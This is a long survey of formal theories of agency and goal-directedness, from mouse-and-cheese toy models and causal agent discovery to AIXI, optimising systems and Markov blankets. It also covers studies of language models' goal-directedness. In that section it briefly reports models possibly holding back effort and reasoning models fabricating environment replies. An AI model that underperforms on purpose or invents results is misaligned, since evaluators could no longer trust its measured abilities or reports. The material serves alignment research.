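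The score also depends on what the observer thinks the system can perceive. In the corridor example, the mouse with a cold always follows an unreliable smell, while the distracted mouse sometimes ignores a more reliable one. An observer who knows what each mouse smelled gives the mouse with a cold the full 0.69 and the distracted mouse 0.08. An observer who knows only where the cheese was sees the same mice succeed 55 and 62 percent of the time and gives them 0.005 and 0.03, so the distracted mouse now scores higher.

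The score depends just as much on which goals the observer considers. If the observer allows utility functions over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including that of a triangle that only moves in circles. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore reveal little. A system may also score low because nobody measured the variable its goal concerns. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different places. We can't tell from a high score in one setting whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

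### A goal for every deterministic policy

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs a theorist could consistently ascribe to a system, instead of scoring goals. They assume that the theorist knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor had earlier asked when a machine's internal states can count as beliefs that obey Bayes' rule. They found that the conditions were fairly weak and that the interpretations were not unique.

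The newer framework centres on the teleo-environment, an imagined world with a goal built in. Like an ordinary environment, it takes in actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal of success or no success, but the system doesn't observe this signal. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. The imagined world doesn't have to resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

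Beliefs of this kind can update towards something that is probably false. Suppose a sailor wants at least one distress message to reach the coastguard, and cannot hear a reply. The first message has a 90 percent chance of getting through. If it does, the coastguard switches to channel A, and otherwise the coastguard stays on channel B. The coastguard is probably on A, but a second message there would be heard only if the first had been, so the chance of success would stay at 90 percent. Sending the second message on B raises the chance to 100 percent, because the coastguard will hear it if they missed the first. The sailor should therefore act as if the coastguard were certainly on B.

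McGregor and colleagues describe an abstract case with this structure and prove a general rule. If a policy is optimal for one teleo-environment, then after any possible series of inputs and actions, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update accounts for the inputs and assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering, because the system's goal affects what it appears to believe.

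The theorist can avoid the odd belief by redefining the goal so that success can happen only once. The sailor then believes, by ordinary Bayesian updating, that the coastguard is 90 percent likely to be on channel A, but sees nothing to gain by sending a message there. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which beliefs the sailor has.

The main theorem of *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so if it is optimal, the policies in the mixture are optimal too, and the optimum isn't unique. Conversely, for any deterministic policy there is a teleo-environment in which the first departure from that policy makes success impossible, so no other policy is optimal. Shah's utility function, which rewards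 a system for doing exactly what it does, relies on the same trick.

McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as a kind of "no-go" result, because being optimal for some goal can't distinguish agents if every deterministic system is. They see this as a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues. The theorem does rule out any test that checks only whether some goal fits the behaviour, but Orseau and colleagues also give each goal a prior weight and compare the goals' predictions with those of devices. A goal that merely copies out the behaviour has a tiny weight or, as in the gridworld, is missing from the list. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out their test, but it makes the test depend entirely on the prior.

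McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to judge which ascriptions are better or more natural. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on what a system can compute or remember. Such limits change the theorem. Suppose a driver must leave the motorway at the second of two identical exits and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he drives past both. His best policy is to choose at random by tossing a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

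### Missing cheese, fine-grained goals and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They make much of their case by changing the mouse example.

If there is no cheese, every strategy for finding it is equally good, so even wandering at random is optimal, and any system can seem to be directed towards anything beyond its influence. MacDermott and colleagues had already answered this with their third property, which gives the mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours remain equally goal-directed. The scores are equal, but they measure evidence in nats, so a score of 0 means there is no evidence that the mouse wants cheese. The same answer applies to a stone that craves cheese but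 cannot move.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. The definition covers this case. If every action brings the same utility, the most random policy that achieves this utility is purely random, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the third property covers the case, because the mouse's choices lead to different states along the way. An observer who thinks the mouse cares about its route could get a different score, but for a different goal.

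The objection about the specificity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, some protein, or relief from hunger. How can an observer tell whether a system pursues a goal or that goal with an extra condition?

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows this problem in practice. They built a windy grid with a cliff, rewarded a policy for reaching any square in a target region, and varied the size of the region. With one target square, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the reward it was maximising. With three squares the score fell to 16.8, because more policies now did well, and with four it was 18.9. But when the researchers searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so it behaved like a policy rewarded only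 for reaching those. For the larger regions, this narrower goal therefore scored higher than the reward the researchers had set.

A theorem in the same paper supports this conclusion. If the mouse can affect its hunger only by getting cheese, it scores at least as high for the goal of getting cheese as for the goal of relieving hunger. An experimenter can tell these goals apart by offering the mouse bread. But no experiment can distinguish two goals if the same action is best for both in every situation the experimenter can create. The same ambiguity affects attempts to infer what humans value.

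Rajcic and Søgaard's last variant puts two mice in the grid, each able to smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Each decision affects the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and the usual method of multiplying probabilities along the arrows no longer works. If the mice compete, each one's best move also depends on what it expects the other to do. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

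Part of this difficulty comes from leaving time out of the diagram. A mouse can respond only to a move the other has already made, so the loop disappears if each time step has its own variables. An observer could then treat the second mouse's policy as part of the first one's environment, as long as that policy stays fixed. If the second mouse learns or bluffs, the first mouse's best policy changes with it, and neither MacDermott and colleagues nor Orseau and colleagues say which policy to assume for the second mouse.

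Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. The three proposals don't claim much more than this. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, MacDermott and colleagues say they measure the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables, and McGregor and colleagues treat attributing goals to a system as optional. Still, once two observers agree on the variables, the goals and the rival prediction, the mouse's behaviour determines the score, so both will calculate the same one.

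### Willingness and capability in language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried to separate what language models can do from what they tend to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with these capabilities − random performance).

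In the corridor, the mouse with the cold scores (0.55 − 0.5) / (0.55 − 0.5) = 1, since it makes full use of its poor sense of smell. The distracted mouse scores (0.62 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.4. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking capability into account might deal with the stone and the black hole. But nothing the stone can do would beat random behaviour, so the formula gives 0/0 and needs a separate rule for such cases.

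The difficult part is finding out how well a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues split a task into subtasks and tested each separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a random error. They asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

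They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using at most five blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

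These results support a distinction between willingness and capability, but the measurement assumes that a model makes a full effort on the small tasks. If it holds back there too, the researchers will underestimate its capability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The formula also considers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may be pursuing that aim when it stops measuring. The researchers left out "thinking" models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the scores provide little evidence about the systems that have replaced these eight.

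Later work extends the distinction to other tendencies. More capability normally helps with a task, but a tendency such as caution can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models success as most likely when a tendency is within an ideal range. The researchers pushed six families of language models towards more or less of a tendency and found that measurements from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Combining tendencies with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a standard set of tendencies so that researchers can compare results across tasks.

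A system may also fail because it is wrong about where things are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well the language model GPT-OSS-20B could find its way across grids when it was shown the whole layout. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97 percent on the smallest grids to 79 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But it also made detours towards a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress.

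They then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many failures may therefore come from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal, and comparing the moves with the real grid alone would not reveal this.

Rajcic and Søgaard had tried a related method, training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier given the networks' raw weights could not identify which task each had learned. This counts against reading goals directly from weights, but Arghal and colleagues decoded beliefs from a single model's activity as it worked.

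Overall, the reconstructed maps predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, and an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. When the researchers altered the activity in single layers at the positions where they had read the maps, the model's choices did not change. Altering all the layers at once did change its choices, but only when done at the positions that described the grid or came immediately before the move. The model may therefore hold the information in the maps at the positions where they were read without using it there to choose its moves.

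## Is an agent a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects?

We cannot tell from a score based on observed behaviour how a system would act if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

Suppose a rock is exactly the right size to block a pipe. No other rock would stop the water better, so a test that measures only how well a thing achieves some outcome could count the rock as an agent. But if somebody widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size and the water flows past it. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit will probably change the price if it finds out that its customers have become more sensitive to it. If an agent must be a system that would act differently if its actions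 had different effects, the rock fails the test, and so does the robot that only twitches, because it would go on twitching whatever the effect.

### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse gets no clue about where the cheese is on any particular run. Its chances of getting cheese are

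going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If an experimenter sets q to 0.1, the two values swap, so a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will start going left. Setting p to 0.25 instead has the same effect, because a mouse on such slippery ice is more likely to reach the right-hand square by trying to go left.

The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which changes sign only when exactly one of the two probabilities crosses 0.5. The experimenter therefore has to choose a change that does this. If p fell only to 0.6, going right would still be better, by 0.58 to 0.42, so a mouse that kept going right would give no evidence either way.

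### Variables and mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues formalize the definition with causal models. A causal model gives each variable an equation that sets its value from its direct causes and random noise. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. An experimenter intervenes on a variable by replacing its equation, for example with a fixed value, and then observes what else changes.

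The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets cheese. These three are object-level variables, which describe what happens in a single run. Kenton and colleagues give each a mechanism variable, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism is p for position, q for getting cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice.

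Researchers who use causal models often assume that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. For example, the relationship between altitude and temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. This assumption fails when an agent is present. Changing q changes the mouse's decision rule, so the diagram needs an arrow from q to the rule. There is no such arrow from the width of the pipe to the size of the rock, because changing the width doesn't change the size.

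The difference between the two types of variable is easier to see over repeated runs. Suppose the mouse can change its rule only between runs. An experimenter who changes q for every run intervenes on a mechanism, and the mouse has a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter instead waits until the mouse has settled on a rule and then moves the mouse to the left square once, they intervene on an object-level variable, and the mouse cannot adapt.

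### From arrows to agents

The first algorithm draws the diagram. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes the first variable and checks whether the second changes too. Doing this for every pair reveals all the arrows, including those between mechanisms.

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, so the arrows alone don't show which of them the mouse cares about for its own sake. The algorithm therefore applies two more checks to each arrow between mechanisms:

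1. **Does the response remain when the source variable no longer affects anything else?** If getting cheese stops depending on position, a mouse that wants cheese will ignore the ice, so the arrow from p fails. Getting cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so the arrow from q passes.
2. **Does the response disappear when the choice no longer affects anything?** If the mouse's choice has no influence on where it ends up, a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to change its rule when q changes. The arrow from q passes again. It would fail if the mouse leaned towards the usual side of the cheese by reflex, because the mouse would keep leaning that way.

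Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks terminal. A second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the object-level variables. Here the only terminal arrow runs from q to the decision rule, so the algorithm labels getting cheese as a utility and the mouse's choice as a decision. When terminal arrows connect decisions and utilities, the algorithm assigns them to the same agent. A diagram without terminal arrows contains no agent. A third algorithm works backwards from the labels to the mechanism arrows.

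Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds to each intervention by maximising expected utility, so the proof covers only idealised agents. The experiment itself can also detect a response from an agent that doesn't always maximise, such as a distracted mouse that goes right on 70 percent of runs before the change and left on 70 percent afterwards.

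Another assumption is that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate group in the diagram. If a robot shares its owner's goal, the algorithm labels both as one agent. The algorithm can also miss an agent whose choices affect its utility only through how another agent reacts to its policy.

The diagrams can also expose mistakes in safety arguments. Earlier researchers had proposed to stop a recommendation system from nudging users towards extreme opinions by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit such models to past clicks. If users began to react differently to recommended content, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would therefore still be adapting to how its recommendations influence people.

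### The future influencing the past

In the mouse's diagram, the object-level arrows run from the choice to the cheese, but the mechanism arrows run the other way. Kenton and colleagues connect this to an idea from Scott Garrabrant, an agent-foundations researcher who describes agency as "time travel" in MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021). An agent models the consequences of its possible actions and chooses on that basis, so in a sense the consequence causes the action.

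Nothing literally travels backwards. Garrabrant explains that an abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the real consequences come after it. In the account of Kenton and colleagues, q comes before the choice because the odds are set before the mouse moves. A mouse that had learned which way to go by trial and error, without predicting an outcome, could therefore pass their test, but it would not fit Garrabrant's description, which requires a model of the consequences.

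Garrabrant doubts that standard causal diagrams can represent such a model properly. The model is a coarse copy of the real outcome, and a detailed description determines a coarse one, so the natural arrow runs from the outcome to the model, which is the wrong direction for explaining the choice. If we put the model first, we can add an identical copy after the outcome, and nothing in the diagram distinguishes the two. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Garrabrant said that a little of this problem appears whenever an agent makes a decision. Kenton and colleagues avoid it by leaving the model out of their diagram, which includes q but not how the mouse comes to know it.

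### Thermostats, people and trained policies

| System | What changes | Does the system adapt? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | The pipe becomes wider | No | No |
| Person | Their actions have new consequences, and somebody tells them | Usually | Yes |
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | No | No |
| Thermostat and its designers | The same, and the designers know | Yes, they build it differently | Yes |
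| Trained, frozen policy | Its actions have new effects | Generally not | Generally not |
| Training process | The same | Yes, it produces a different policy | Yes |

If an existing thermostat were connected to a cooler instead of a heater, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room, making the room colder. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. Similarly, most policies produced by reinforcement learning would change only if developers retrained them in the new environment. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because it means simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

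But if the creation process is included, many systems pass the test. A plumber who chose a rock to block a pipe would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, accepted a similar consequence in the comments on Kenton's 2022 post about the paper. He credited the agency behind a spinal reflex to evolution, which would have given people other reflexes if their surroundings had been different. He suggested calling systems "proper agents" if they are agents in themselves and don't just inherit agency from whatever made them. A human would qualify, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably would not. He called these ideas half-developed.

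### A frozen network in a conversation

Large language models make the conclusion about frozen policies less clear. Developers normally fix a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, before people use it. Yet if a user tells the model that somebody has swapped two buttons, it can press the other one instead.

Whether the model's policy has changed depends on what counts as a policy. If a policy covers every possible history, the model's policy stayed the same and the user's message only changed the history. But we could also describe the mouse as following one fixed rule for learning from experience. The mouse passes the test only if its policy is the rule it currently uses to choose left or right. By that standard, the model's policy has changed too.

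In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues adopt the definition from *Discovering Agents* and divide it into three abilities: generating actions towards an objective, representing how actions relate to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes. Each ability comes in degrees. They exclude thermostats because they cannot adapt, but credit language models with "contextual" adaptation, which uses the conversation so far and leaves the weights unchanged. They rank systems by judgement rather than measurement, and place language models lowest on representing outcomes because they think these models have only correlations between prompts and responses.

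More recent systems adapt to the results of their own actions. In *Zeva* (2026), a robot attempts a task several times with a frozen policy. The system records what the robot saw, what it did and what changed as a result, and the policy uses these records to choose later actions. This closely resembles the mouse's repeated runs on the ice. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), a frozen language model retrieves a skill from an external memory and acts on it, and the system then updates the memory using feedback. The network and its memory together adapt from one task to the next, though the network alone doesn't. The part that adapts belongs to the running system, whereas the designers who would adapt a thermostat are outside it.

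*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes reasoning within a temporary context from continual learning, because the context does not persistently update the whole system. But the definition from *Discovering Agents* doesn't require a change to last. For example, a person who knows the cheese has moved can go left today, even if they will have forgotten by tomorrow.

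A frozen network can therefore count as an agent for the length of a conversation if it responds to what its actions would achieve. Pressing a different button because it was told to isn't enough. An experimenter could adapt the second check by telling the model that neither button does anything. If the model still changes buttons when told of the swap, the change doesn't depend on the consequences.

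### What the experimenter has to supply

The test gives only a yes or a no, so it doesn't distinguish a mouse that changes direction after two runs from one that needs a thousand. In a later post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and which changes it can handle. A person who puts on a coat when cold adapts much faster than a species, which may take many generations to evolve warmer fur.

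The system also has to be aware of the change. If the cheese moves and the mouse keeps going right, it may not want cheese, or it may not have noticed. Repeated runs give it a chance to learn, but the experimenter has to decide how long to wait. If the chess program searches ahead using stored rules, it will play differently after a programmer edits the rule for knights, but it is unclear whether the edit informs the program of a change or turns it into a different program.

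The labels depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. With all three in the diagram, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the utility if correctness is left out. In the abstract of the journal version, they add that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

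The experimenter must also say which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that it never defines a mechanism. They compare two versions of essentially the same mouse model, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with mechanism labels. Their own measure doesn't need the labels, but they suggest interventions could help distinguish a system's real goals from goals that only happen to fit its behaviour in one setting.

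Ryan Carey, another researcher who works on causal models of agents, raised the problem that physical systems don't come with labels. Nothing in an ant's body is marked as a policy or as a representation of what its actions achieve. Everitt replied that repeated interactions provide a natural division. For example, if a program repeatedly chooses a lever and receives a reward, its policy in the second round depends on which lever it chose in the first and what reward it received. If we leave those first-round events out of the diagram, a direct arrow remains from the process that generates rewards to the later policy, which is the mechanism arrow the test needs.

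The method works best when policies change slowly. A longer comment on the same post objects that people can change their policy after a single event. Someone who slips once may cross the rest of the ice differently, so the policy can change during a run in which it was supposed to stay fixed. Carey concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to identify them in practice. Everitt agreed that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He thinks the definition is useful mainly because it describes an experiment that someone could run in principle.

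## How could agency be found in a physical system?

The tests so far assume that someone has already separated the agent from its environment. An experimenter knows that the mouse is one thing and the corridor another, that the smell is an input and that the turn is an output. A physicist's description of the same scene gives the positions and velocities of a huge number of particles, without any of these labels. To find agency in that description, we would have to work out the mouse's boundary, inputs, outputs and goal from how the particles move.

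### An agent outside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no screen or controller, and she is made of the same material as everything around her, so the world can alter her and she can alter herself. She is also too small to hold an accurate model of her world. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that a complete model would have to include a model of herself as big as she is.

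AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical version of Alexei. At step k it chooses the action

a_k = arg max Σ … max Σ [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where each "max" is over an action, the sums before the bracket are over the observations and rewards that might follow it, and the last sum is over programs q. AIXI considers every program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its actions. It weights each one by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to step m, assuming that it will go on choosing well. Suppose only two programs fit, a 10-bit one in which the left lever pays and a 12-bit one in which the right lever pays. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives the left lever an 80 percent chance of paying.

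AIXI cannot represent its own hardware. It considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, because no algorithm can carry out its sum over programs, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a Cartesian dualist because it treats its policy as something that no event in the environment can overwrite. If a saw were about to cut through its processor, AIXI could at most predict that its actions would stop having any effect, not that the saw would change how it chooses them.

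An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. The 2025 paper proves that a version of AIXI that does this still fails. Part of the problem is that the mathematics gives no useful guarantee about the sequence of actions, so the analysis has to assume the worst case. Earlier, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defined a measure of intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, limits it and can modify it.

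Self-prediction also makes it unclear what choosing means. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. If it can predict with certainty from its own code that it will take the $10, it assigns probability 0 to taking the $5, and the usual formula for the expected value of taking the $5 gives 0/0.

A program that reasons by proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more than taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. If the program found a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that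 a proof of a sentence would make it true, we can prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the program finds this proof and takes the $5.

### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the alignment researcher Alex Flint defines an optimising system without first drawing a boundary between agent and environment. It is a physical system that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing causing the change and the thing being changed.

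A ball in a bowl qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the bowl, even if someone nudges it along the way. Billiard balls do not qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

People building a house qualify too. Flint imagines sealing the builders in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. The target set contains the configurations in which a house matches the blueprint. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. They can recover from many more kinds of disturbance than the ball can, so Flint calls the system more robust.

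Anyone who knows how a system behaves can check where its basin ends. Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess x and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (x² − 2)². The program has a basin, but it is smaller than Flint thought. He says the program will reach the same answer even if someone overwrites the guess with any other number while it runs. But if the new guess is −1, the program goes to minus the square root of two, and if it is 0, the program stays there. With his step size, a guess of 16 overshoots to −0.256 and also ends at the negative root.

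The definition does less well at separating an agent from what it acts on. Flint suggests looking for a part that is fragile while the rest is not. A robot moving a vase can adjust if someone shifts the vase, but may stop working if someone changes a few bits of its memory. But the fragile parts are the ones that are hard to replace, and these need not be the parts that pursue the goal. In the sealed chamber, burning all the timber stops the house from being built as surely as removing all the builders does, while losing one builder in ten may make little difference.

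Flint accepts that many systems can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. When a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl, the ball, the bowl and gravity all contribute, so no single part is the optimiser. A tree grows to its full size after losing branches, and can even regrow from a cut trunk, but no part of it optimises another. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, had asked whether a person's liver optimises their income, since they couldn't earn money without it. Flint compares this to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

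Retargetability comes closer to what people mean by agency. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change gives it a different target without making it less robust. Changing a few lines on the blueprint produces a different house, but no tiny change to the ball makes it settle halfway up the bowl. But a thermostat is also retargetable, because turning its dial changes its target temperature.

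Given the laws of motion, a set of variables and a target, physics determines whether a system converges. Choosing different variables can reverse the answer. Flint says that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimising system, because nearly all arrangements of its matter are already close to the disordered state it is heading for. A metal bar that is hot at one end is a weak optimiser for the same reason if we describe it atom by atom, but if we describe only the temperature along the bar, it looks like a strong one, because it moves from countless possible patterns to a single even one. An observer also has to choose a time limit or assume an outside source of power, since everything in a sealed chamber eventually runs down. *Defining optimization* calls convergence in very simple systems "boring" optimization, which is a judgement about what interests people.

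### A boundary made of probabilities

A Markov blanket is a statistical way to draw the missing boundary. It is a set of variables that makes the inside of a system independent of the outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

In the corridor, the smell comes from the side with the cheese 80 percent of the time. Suppose a cell in the mouse's brain registers the side of the smell correctly 90 percent of the time. If the cheese is on the left, the cell registers "left" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the cheese is on the right, the probability is 0.26, so the cell's response is correlated with the cheese's location. But the smell screens the cell off from the cheese, which means that once we know the smell came from the left, the cell registers "left" with probability 0.9 wherever the cheese is.

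Researchers divide the blanket into sensory states, which the inside cannot influence directly, and active states, which the outside cannot influence directly. *Answering Schrödinger's question* says that a blanket could be the surface of a cell, the states of our sense organs, or "carefully chosen" nodes of the World Wide Web surrounding a province. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues that every living system has a blanket and that small systems with blankets can combine into larger systems with blankets.

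The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, links such a boundary to inference. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* states the principle broadly, as the claim that any physical thing we can separate from its environment looks as if it infers the properties of that environment. If this is right, a physicist who finds a blanket can also identify beliefs in the matter inside it.

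Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, set out the original argument step by step. Write ψ for the outside, s for the sensory states, a for the active states and λ for the inside. The system is assumed to settle into a steady pattern, in which each state has a long-run probability p*. Its average motion can then be written in terms of slopes in ln p*, together with a part that circulates without making the state more or less probable. The next step introduces a belief q about the outside, encoded by the inside, and rewrites the motion of a and λ as descent on the free energy

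F = −ln p*(s, a, λ) + KL[q(ψ | λ) ‖ p*(ψ | s, a, λ)].

The first term is surprise, which is larger for less probable states. The second term measures how far the belief is from the correct probabilities given the state of everything except the outside world. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the belief equals those probabilities.

In a simplified calculation for the mouse, the first term includes only the smell. A smell from the left has a probability of 0.5, so its surprise is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. After this smell, the mouse should give the left a probability of 80 percent. If it still thinks the two sides are equally likely, the second term is 0.22 and the free energy is 0.92. Updating to 80 percent reduces the second term to zero and the free energy to 0.69. Action can reduce the first term by keeping the animal in the states it normally occupies, which is how the theory describes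 goals such as staying warm.

### Does the argument work?

Biehl and colleagues found that researchers had been using different definitions of a blanket. One requires that the inside and the outside don't affect each other directly. Another requires the long-run probabilities to meet the statistical condition above, and neither requirement implies the other.

Two things that don't influence each other directly can still be correlated after we fix the current state of what connects them, because both can remember its past states. Suppose two people never talk but read the same noticeboard, which someone wipes every night. We can't learn yesterday's message from today's blank board, but both people may remember it, so their thoughts remain correlated. In a simple linear version, a fluctuating signal has a variance of 1 and fades at rate 1, and two quantities drift towards it, also at rate 1.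 The covariance between the two quantities is 1/2, and it is still 1/4 when we hold the signal's current value fixed.

A later version of the theory adds an assumption that removes some of the circulating motion. Biehl and colleagues show that when this assumption is combined with the condition on direct influences, the sensory states no longer affect the inside directly, and the active states no longer affect the outside directly. This makes it doubtful that "sensory" and "active" are accurate names for them.

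Their main objection concerns the belief q. If q depends only on the inside, as in the original formula, the claim that such a belief always exists is false, and they give a counterexample. If q may also depend on s and a, the claim is trivially true, because we can define q to be the correct probabilities. Even where the free energy has the right slopes, the belief need not be correct. The original argument depends on inferring that the second term is zero because its slope is zero, but a term with zero slope can still be greater than zero.

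*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) replies that some of Biehl and colleagues' points "are correct and none confound the FEP". It discusses the circulating motion and the difference between exact and approximate inference. If the inference is only approximate, the belief need not equal the correct probabilities. But then the theory needs a standard for how close it must be, because under a loose enough standard almost any correlation between inside and outside would count as a belief. Biehl and colleagues say their criticism doesn't affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy, and they leave open whether others can repair the derivation.

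*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) objects to treating Markov blankets as the physical boundaries of agents, even if the mathematics works. Blankets began as a tool for reasoning with statistical models. A forecaster who knows the blanket of a variable can ignore everything else when predicting it. The paper calls these "Pearl blankets", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and calls the supposed physical boundaries "Friston blankets". It distinguishes a scientist using a model to study a mouse, which is inference with a model, from the mouse itself inferring things across its blanket, which is inference within a model. The paper argues that the claim about the mouse's own inference needs further philosophical premises, which the mathematics cannot supply.

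The published responses disagree about how to fix this. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) places the interpretations on a continuum instead of sorting them into two kinds. *There is no "inference within a model"* concludes, more pessimistically than Bruineberg and colleagues, that neither kind of blanket can determine where a mind ends. Spector and Graham (2022) point out that the free energy principle doesn't specify which large-scale or small-scale variables to use. This matters for finding agents because a blanket exists only relative to a list of variables.

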